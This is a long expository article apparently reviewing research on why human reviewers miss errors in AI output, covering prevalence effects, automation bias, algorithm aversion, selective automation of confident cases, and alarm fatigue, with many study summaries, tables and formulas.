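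Finally, the model assumes that the reviewer would find any fault eventually. Suppose instead that this reviewer cannot see a fifth of the AI's faults. With a 10 percent error rate, 2 percent of drafts then go out with hidden faults on top of the usual 0.85 percent, which more than triples the total. The reviewer should also check for about 11 minutes instead of 12, because more searching won't find the hidden faults. In this case a better AI does reduce the errors that escape, provided that it makes fewer of the hidden ones. If training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, 2 percent of drafts will still have hidden faults. Audits by the same reviewer would not reveal the problem, because the reviewer would miss the same faults again.

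## Why do reviewers miss errors when most of the work is correct?

In the models of checking, reviewers look carefully for as long as the benefit justifies the effort. Real reviewers also miss errors because they need more evidence to call something an error when errors are rare, because their attention slips, and because a reliable AI gives them less reason to look. These causes often occur together but affect review differently. Reviewers who need more evidence have a higher criterion, while those whose attention slips have lower sensitivity. Reviewers who see less reason to look may never open the source, which leaves them with no evidence to judge.

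### Rare faults raise the criterion

Much of the evidence comes from studies of visual search, in which people report whether an image contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Laboratory experiments usually put a target in half of the images, but many targets are far rarer in practice. Screening mammograms in North America find three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

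In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for a letter T among Ls. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among the people who show it.

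Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches for rare targets with searches in which about half the images contained a target. Rarity raised the criterion, meaning how much evidence people needed before reporting a target, by 1.80 standard deviations, which is a very large shift. It had no reliable effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a target was present. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can mean that weaker results went unpublished.

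People who search for rare targets also tend to give up sooner. The leading account of the prevalence effect therefore has two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to identify a target and one for how long they search before answering "absent".

The criterion shifted further in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Without feedback, the criterion can move the other way. Levari and colleagues found that when one category became rarer in a sorting task, people began to put more borderline items in it. A reviewer who never learns how accepted work turned out might likewise start flagging trivial problems. In visual search, however, withholding feedback usually weakened or removed the prevalence effect without reversing it.

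### When adding reviewers adds misses

Whether a second reviewer is a good safeguard depends on how the reviewers combine their answers. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous "blasts" or normal cells. In one experiment, 57 students practiced with feedback and then worked without it. Before each block of 80 images, the researchers told them what share were blasts. For one group, that share was 10 percent in most blocks, and these students missed 51.1 percent of the blasts on average.

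Epping and colleagues then drew seven students' answers at random for each image and took the majority answer. In most conditions, the majority made fewer errors of both kinds than individual students did. But when only 10 percent of the cells were blasts, the majority missed more of them than the average student, and misses became more common as the number of votes rose from one to seven.

A simple formula explains why. Let p be the chance that a reviewer catches a fault, and suppose three reviewers judge it independently. At least two of them catch it with probability

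p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If reviewers work independently and are equally likely to catch a fault, a majority vote catches more faults than a single reviewer when each catches more than half, and fewer when each catches less than half. A majority vote among three reviewers catches 78 percent of faults if each reviewer catches 70 percent, but only 22 percent if each catches 30 percent. At the students' average of 48.9 percent, three voters would catch 48.4 percent and seven would catch 47.6 percent, so under these assumptions voting does only slight harm.

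The formula assumes that all faults are equally hard to see. If they are not, it applies to each fault separately. Reviewers who catch most faults can still outvote the one person who noticed a subtle one. Requiring a closer look after any single rejection avoids this. Three independent reviewers who each miss 51.1 percent of faults would all miss the same fault only 13 percent of the time, although every reviewer's false alarms would also trigger a closer look. But people who work together may not be independent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which having two people search together did not improve detection of rare targets.

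### Attention over long watches and competing tasks

The prevalence effect can appear from the start of a session, whereas the vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as a session goes on. Norman Mackworth studied this decline in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force became concerned that radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed more of them after the first half hour.

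In such experiments, the signal disappears after a moment, whereas a document stays on the screen. The results therefore apply more directly to a person watching an AI agent act in real time than to an editor checking a summary. The editor can still lose concentration, but can go back and reread.

Competing tasks cause a different problem, complacency, which means monitoring automation less closely than it needs. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation stayed equally reliable noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed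 failures very well with either kind of automation.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attribute complacency to how people divide their attention. Manual tasks need attention and automated ones usually seem not to, so people focus on the manual ones. This works well until the automation fails. Experts become complacent too, and simple practice doesn't stop it. A programmer who answers messages while an AI agent edits code is in a similar position.

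People can follow faulty automation even when they have only one task. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people did this when reading heart traces or looking for cancer in scans. Lyell and Coiera linked this to how hard it was to verify the automation's output.

Attention may also help explain the prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some people and 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, especially when targets were rare. Once the statistical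 models included mind wandering, adding prevalence hardly improved their predictions of who would miss a target.

Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the prevalence effect, though probably not all of it. There are reasons to be cautious about even that conclusion. The rare-target group clearly had more mind wandering than the other group only on displays that contained a target. On displays without one, which made up 90 percent of those the rare-target group saw, the two groups did not differ clearly. People could not know in advance which displays had a target, so a general loss of interest should have affected both kinds. Some people may instead have inferred from how the search went whether their mind had wandered. Frequent lapses should also reduce sensitivity, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable reduction across their much larger set of studies.

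### How a better AI can reduce effort

Reviewers may also look less carefully because they know the AI is good. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, examines this with a model and a field experiment on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. An AI provides a signal, which the recruiter uses to estimate the chance that the candidate is good. The recruiter can decide from this estimate or put in effort C to find out for certain. A right decision is worth 1, so the effort is worthwhile only if the estimated chance lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI is wrong less often, but more of its signals fall outside that range, where the recruiter doesn't check them.

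The table applies the model to a case in which half of the candidates are good and C is 0.1.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter does not check | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | none |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 0.2% |

Improving the AI from 75 to 85 percent accuracy leads to more wrong decisions, but the recruiter is still better off because the effort saved outweighs the harm from the errors. The loss comes from outputs that people stop checking altogether, as in Lijo's model for drafts that take time to understand.

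Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a software engineering job, based only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a known right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to receive either no AI advice or advice from an AI that was about 75 percent, about 85 percent or more than 99 percent accurate. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy.

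Each recruiter judged 44 résumés. They judged four alone and eight with an AI, if they had one, and learned after each of these whether they were right. The main results come from the other 32, for which they got no feedback. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 who failed an attention check, which left 162. Each average below for recruiters with an AI is the average for recruiters without one plus the estimated effect of that AI.

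| AI's accuracy | Recruiter followed the AI | Right decisions | Score from 1 to 10 | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the 75 percent AI than with the 85 percent one, but the evidence is weak. The difference in right decisions is one percentage point, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect (p = 0.52). The difference is at the edge of statistical significance on the score from 1 to 10, which also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision (p = 0.05 and 0.06 in two versions of the analysis).

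The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé with the AI that was 75 percent accurate than with the one that was 85 percent accurate. But those with the more accurate AI spent almost as long as those with no AI, and opened about as many sections of each résumé. So the better AI did little to reduce recruiters' usual effort. The weaker AI made them look longer, perhaps because they knew it was wrong a quarter of the time.

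Distrust can also make reviewers less accurate. Recruiters whose AI was right 85 percent of the time were right about 74 percent of the time, so they would have been about 11 percentage points more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. They must have overridden at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100. In the model, reviewers who make an effort always find the truth, but recruiters working alone were right only 72 percent of the time, so more effort can lead them to replace correct recommendations with wrong decisions.

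Recruiters were no less accurate on the last 16 scored résumés than on the first 16. An hour may be too short for attention to decline much, or reading résumés may be different enough from watching a dial that attention doesn't decline in the same way.

### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

Automation bias takes two forms that need different explanations. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak when people follow an automated system without consulting easily available evidence that would have contradicted it, and strong when people know about contradicting evidence and still follow the system. An editor who accepts a wrong figure in an AI's summary without opening the original report shows weak automation bias. If the editor opens the report, sees a different figure and keeps the AI's, the bias is strong.

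Jovchevski and colleagues compare the weak form to negligence and the strong form to deference to an authority. They discuss studies by Skitka and colleagues that suggest the causes differ too. When contradicting information was in plain view, people who believed computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow wrong advice. When the information took more effort to find, this belief mattered less and vigilance mattered more.

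Counting wrong decisions doesn't show whether people failed to look at the evidence or looked at it and still decided wrongly. In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, 75 percent of pilots using an automated checklist followed its advice to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using a traditional checklist, 25 percent shut it down. The cockpit instruments contradicted the automated advice, but these percentages don't show how many pilots had read them. To find out, researchers need a record of what people looked at. Lijo had such a record for the AI reviewer, and all of its misses came from not looking.

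*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments from the previous decade, with 19,774 participants in total. It adds evidence that experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. For example, in a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms with an AI, the least experienced were right 79.7 percent of the time when the AI was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

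Not every study found automation bias. In three, people more readily accepted advice that matched what they already believed. In one, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. A reviewer with this tendency may accept a wrong output because it fits their beliefs rather than because it came from a machine.

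Romeo and Conti also describe a study in which people who checked an AI's hiring recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Warning them that the AI could be wrong led to more checking, but stressing their personal responsibility did not. This suggests that reviewers miss some errors because they don't look for them. Romeo and Conti cannot estimate how many, because they treat complacency and automation bias as the same thing, and the studies they reviewed most commonly measured how often people agreed with wrong recommendations.

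### How much of this is bias?

Some extra misses are sensible when faults are rare, as Ana's example showed. If a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the best criterion misses 16 percent of faults when half of the outputs are faulty and 54 percent when a tenth are. If the reviewer kept the old criterion when faults became rarer, 84 percent of decisions would be right, compared with 93 percent under the new one. The students who missed 51.1 percent of blasts at 10 percent prevalence may therefore have used a sensible criterion for getting as many images right as possible.

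Accepting the same miss rate in a clinic would be a serious mistake. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, this reviewer would do best with a criterion that leads them to miss about 5 percent of faults and reject 35 percent of sound outputs. A bias is a departure from the best policy for the job, so researchers have to know how bad each kind of error is before they can measure one.

An experiment could test whether reviewers respond to the cost of a miss by changing that cost and nothing else. All reviewers would know that a tenth of the outputs are faulty. One group would lose as much pay for a miss as for a false alarm, and the other would lose 30 times as much for a miss. If their sensitivity (d′) is 2, reviewers who minimize their expected losses would miss 54 percent of the faulty outputs in the first group and 5 percent in the second. A miss rate near one half in both groups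 would show that reviewers respond to rarity but not to cost. Recording which sources they opened would show whether the larger penalty made them check more. If sensitivity fell during the session in both groups, that would suggest failing attention.

Evidence suggests that people respond to stakes, but perhaps too little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all rewards were equal. When one target had a higher reward and another was more common, prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. Dell'Acqua's experiment doesn't show whether people respond to stakes, because it varied the AI's accuracy but offered every recruiter the same bonus.

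A reviewer can also have good reason to follow an AI against their own reading of the evidence. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 percent of the time and a reviewer 80 percent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 83 percent of the time. A reviewer who sides with it may appear to have a strong automation bias but is making the better choice, unless the evidence in that case is unusually clear.

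To identify real cases of strong automation bias, researchers would have to show the evidence to people who do not see the AI's answer and measure how often they judge it correctly. They could then show other people the same evidence along with the answer of an AI of known accuracy. Using Bayes' rule, they could work out when the AI is still more likely to be right than the evidence against it. Reviewers who read the evidence and follow the AI in the remaining cases are giving the AI's answer too much weight.

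## What does too much distrust cost?

A reviewer can also give an AI's answer too little weight, as some of Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when they overrode an AI that was right more often than they were. Distrust lowers accuracy when people replace right answers with wrong ones, and it wastes time when they check work that didn't need it. Experiments have measured both effects, and the size of each depends largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

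### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments on whether people would bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In three, participants used application data to forecast how well business school students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. Before betting, some participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true answers, some saw how a person's did, some saw both and some saw neither.

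People's errors were larger than the model's in every experiment, by 15 to 29 percent in forecasts about the students and 90 to 97 percent in forecasts about the states. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of those who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, 83 percent saw the model do better, and even they tended to avoid it.

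Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, since its forecasts of a student's rank were off by about 23 percentiles on average and people who had not seen it at work may have expected better. The mistake was trusting human forecasts as much or more. In the first experiment, participants who saw both sets of forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 2.63 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.66, although their own forecasts were off by 27 percentiles on average. Most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human. Seeing a person's larger errors did not consistently lower confidence in that person.

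Reviewers may be especially prone to this because their job is to find the AI's mistakes. They know which errors they caught but seldom learn when they have rejected a sound output, so they can underrate the AI relative to their own judgment.

### Preferring the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The true weight was 164. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction showed a similar result.

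These findings are compatible, because the experiments differed in what people had seen and what they were comparing. The people guessing weights had not seen the algorithm make errors. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no forecasts also chose the algorithm more often than the human. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with other people's advice, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

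Distrust also depends on the task. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) observe that people readily use algorithms to navigate but resist them for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided when offered a simple choice between a human and an algorithm across diverse settings. People are therefore not averse to algorithms in general, but reviewers often work under conditions that produce aversion. They have seen the AI err, they compare its output with their own judgment, and they may be experts.

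People can also prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still underuse it. Logg and colleagues note that people should usually count advice from one randomly chosen person about as much as their own estimate. The advice of 163 pounds deserved more than that because it was the average of 415 guesses, but even people who thought it came from an algorithm counted it less than their own estimate.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. Reviewers who can edit a draft have this kind of control, although each edit could also make something correct wrong.

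### Whether people improve on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

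The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations.

One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly, because the AI was right 73 percent of the time on both of these tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
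|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The people made the final decision, so any difference between the last two columns comes from answers on which they overrode the AI. Overriding it led to a net loss of four right answers per 100 hotel reviews and a net gain of 17 per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

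These experiments all predate current AI systems, and about 85 percent of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.19 standard deviations, but with only 34 results this could be chance. Outperforming both is also a demanding standard, because an organization that hasn't measured its people and its AI separately doesn't know which should do the work alone.

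More recent results show both losses and gains. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to review a published social science study. The teams had to reproduce selected results from the original data and code, and look for coding errors. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article, code or data themselves.

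| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams and had no measurable disadvantage. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Distrusting the AI completely would have been a good policy here, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found for tasks that people do better than AI.

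The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current models, and Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound on what AI can do. They also suggest that teams with AI may have felt less responsible for the outcome. Human review was not thorough either, since the average team across all three groups missed 85 percent of the errors that the organizers already knew about.

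Combining people and AI has worked better in medical diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and models made different errors that partly canceled out. Human judgment can therefore add information even when the AI is good. The benefit depends on how the two judgments are combined, and a single reviewer who can overrule the AI may combine them badly.

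### When a person's involvement lowers accuracy

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured where people add to an AI's accuracy and where they reduce it. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search on its subject. After judging each statement, they learned whether it was true. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a $20 prize.

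The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers used the known answers to calibrate its scores, so that about 80 percent of statements scored 0.80 were true. They explained this to the participants and tested their understanding.

Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true. Someone who always follows the AI answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, and is right with probability

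max(x, 1 − x)

Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x and can look for their own evidence gives the right answer. If V(x) is above max(x, 1 − x), the person improves on the AI. If it is below, the person lowers accuracy by changing more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. V(x) would never be below max(x, 1 − x) for someone who weighed the evidence correctly, because they would keep the AI's answer when their own evidence was too weak to change it.

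In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. These are four points on the resulting curve:

| AI's probability of "true" | Right answers from following the AI | Right answers from people who saw that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69 and worse outside that range. Overall, they were right 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI, because their gains on statements the AI was uncertain about roughly canceled their losses on those it was confident about.

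### Five ways to divide the work

The curve suggests letting the AI decide the confident cases and sending the rest to people, which is called selective automation. Agarwal and colleagues used V(x) to predict how accurate this and other policies would be. They then tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each. The table adds a sixth policy, full automation, whose accuracy is that of the AI alone. Times are averages over all statements, including those no person saw.

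| Policy | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's scores | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's score | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three coarse AI scores | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its scores | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its score | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
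| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |

When people had to decide every case themselves, seeing the AI's score helped them considerably. But with the score, they spent 45 seconds per statement and were still a point less accurate than the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut human time by more than half.

Selective automation also beat full automation, by 1.6 points, so people's judgment helped. At 20 seconds per statement, each additional right answer took about 21 minutes of human time. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

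Showing people the AI's score on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A score near 0.5 gives people very little information. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, and hardly any from having both work on the same case. Vaccaro and colleagues could barely assess this kind of division, because only three of their 106 experiments divided the work in advance.

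Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a more elaborate system, a statistical rule using both the AI's score and the person's own probability estimate, would be right 75.3 percent of the time, hardly better than the 74.9 percent from the best policy they tested. Exaggerating the AI's confidence to make people follow it would not help for long either. They estimated that accuracy would fall to 73.3 percent once people learned to discount the exaggeration, slightly below the 73.5 percent they predicted for scores shown without exaggeration.

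The predictions from V(x) were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy for all five policies. They rest on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This is not quite true, because statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people. People who saw no scores therefore did better than predicted, but the ranking of the main policies held.

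### Distrusting the AI or overrating oneself

People can underuse an AI because they undervalue its evidence or overvalue their own. Logg and colleagues had asked which explanation applied to earlier research on algorithms, and Agarwal and colleagues tried to answer that question. They used the part of the experiment without AI scores to infer how strong each participant's own evidence was, then estimated how people combined that evidence with the AI's.

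Suppose a person has two independent sources of evidence about a statement, an AI's judgment and their own search, and that true and false statements are equally common. The right method is to multiply the odds from each source. If the AI puts the odds that the statement is true at 4 to 1, and the search suggests odds of 7 to 3 that it is false, the combined odds that it is true are 4 times 3/7, or about 1.71 to 1. That is a 63 percent chance, so the person should side with the AI.

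Participants gave the AI's evidence slightly too little weight and their own far too much. In effect, they raised the AI's odds to the power 0.8 and their own to the power 1.6, where 1 would be correct for both. In this example, they would put the chance that the statement is true at 44 percent and overrule the AI. They were also overconfident, since 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16 percent of those they called definitely true were false.

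Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. The exact figures are less certain than the accuracy of the five policies, because they come from a model of how people form beliefs and the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance.

Professional radiologists in an earlier experiment by Agarwal and others made the opposite mistake. The estimated powers were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.87 for their own, so they weighed their own evidence about correctly but largely ignored the AI's. With the odds in the example, they would have arrived at 41 percent and also overruled the AI. People can therefore overrule the AI for different reasons and need different remedies. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might help the radiologists, but the fact-checkers would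 probably benefit more from seeing how often they themselves were wrong.

Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40 percent less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it scored at 0.5. The reduced effort made their own evidence only slightly less accurate. In this experiment, people lost more by overvaluing what they found than by searching less.

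### What a better AI changes

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later estimated what would happen if people instead used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to the web. They scored 5,000 of the statements with each model and assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had in the experiment.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
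|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best selective policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases the best policy sends to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, the best mixed policy barely beats full automation. It still sends about one statement in seven to a person, but for most of these, the person and the AI are almost equally accurate. The average gain from sending a statement to a person falls from about 5 percentage points to less than 3.

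Distrust does much more harm when the AI is better, because people have more right answers to overturn and fewer wrong ones to correct. In these estimates, having people decide every case was slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse with Sol.

No one in the experiment worked with Sol, and people might defer more to a system they knew to be better. Some of Sol's apparent errors were mistakes in the database. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4 percent, but such mistakes count against people too, so it is unclear how they affect the comparison.

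### The case for keeping a person on confident cases

Selective automation is safe only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates how often it is right. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate GPT-4o's scores because they had the right answers for almost 42,000 statements. They point out that anyone with a sample of scores and right answers can do the same, and can recalibrate as the work slowly changes. Calibration solves the problem for stable tasks with checkable answers. It doesn't help when a new kind of case arrives suddenly, or when confidence barely predicts accuracy, as Ahuja found for summaries of company filings. A person who reads the confident cases might notice such a failure, but an automated process would keep accepting the output.

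The study also counts every error equally. If accepting a false statement is 30 times as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold for rejection is again about a 3.2 percent chance that the statement is false. An AI acting alone should then reject a statement that it scores at 0.81, although most such rejections would be mistakes. V(x) cannot show whether a person would do better, because it combines both kinds of error in one number. The method can handle other goals if researchers measure the right outcome. These researchers recorded which mistakes people made, so they could calculate the best policy for when one kind of error is worse than the other, but the ranges in which they recommend automation apply only when both kinds are equally bad.

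The participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on each statement. Experts with more time and better sources might have a much higher V(x). The study can address this possibility only by comparing its own participants. Those who had been more accurate on earlier statements did somewhat better, but designing a separate policy for them would have raised their accuracy by only about 0.3 points. The study doesn't show on which cases a lawyer or a senior programmer would be less accurate than the AI. But on cases where the AI is right 95 percent of the time, even experts who make the final decision raise accuracy only if they are right more than 95 percent of the time after seeing the AI's answer.

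Finally, review has purposes other than accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. People affected by a decision may also want someone who can explain it and answer for it. The fact-checking study does not measure how much this is worth, but it found that requiring a person to decide every case lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o and took an extra 25 seconds per statement. The estimated loss with Sol is 3.7 points.

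An organization may also want people to look at confident cases so that it learns when the AI gets worse. They can do this by auditing a random sample of the AI's decisions, without having the final decision on every case. The rule for clean audits gives the sample size needed to show that errors are rare enough. But the auditors have to be more accurate than the AI. The participants in this experiment, who had a search link and 45 seconds, would have reported many errors that were not there.

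## What do frequent false alarms do to reviewers?

A patient monitor, a code-analysis tool or a second AI may flag possible problems for a reviewer, who decides which flags to act on. When faults are rare, most flags are false alarms even if the detector is good. People who see many false alarms may respond slowly to real ones or ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

### Why most warnings about rare faults are false

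Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, it flags 90 of those, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound outputs. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or 15 percent, are right. With an error prevalence of q, a catch rate of H and a false alarm rate of F, the share of flags that are right is

qH/[qH + (1 − q)F]

| Error prevalence | True flags per 10,000 outputs | False flags per 10,000 outputs | Share of flags that are right |
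|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that it is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. When 1 percent of outputs contain errors, half of this detector's flags will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than 0.9 percent of sound outputs. When 0.1 percent contain errors, the limit is 0.09 percent. So if an AI starts making a tenth as many errors, the tool that checks it needs about a tenth of its old false alarm rate to keep its flags as trustworthy.

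### Alarms and alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with frequent false alarms for decades. In adult intensive care units, devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. More than 80 percent of these alarms need no intervention.

Some of those alarms are true. For example, a patient's oxygen level may drop below the limit and recover within seconds. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8 percent of alarms were valid and 15.3 percent were false, and another in which a change in the patient or a fault in a machine had properly triggered only 16.9 percent. These figures depend heavily on what researchers count as a good alarm. A true alarm that needs no action may wear down a nurse's attention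 as much as a false one. In a survey reported in *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response.

Researchers have more direct evidence of how doctors respond to prescribing alerts, which appear when a doctor orders a drug that might be unsafe for the patient. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of the alerts. An earlier analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90 percent.

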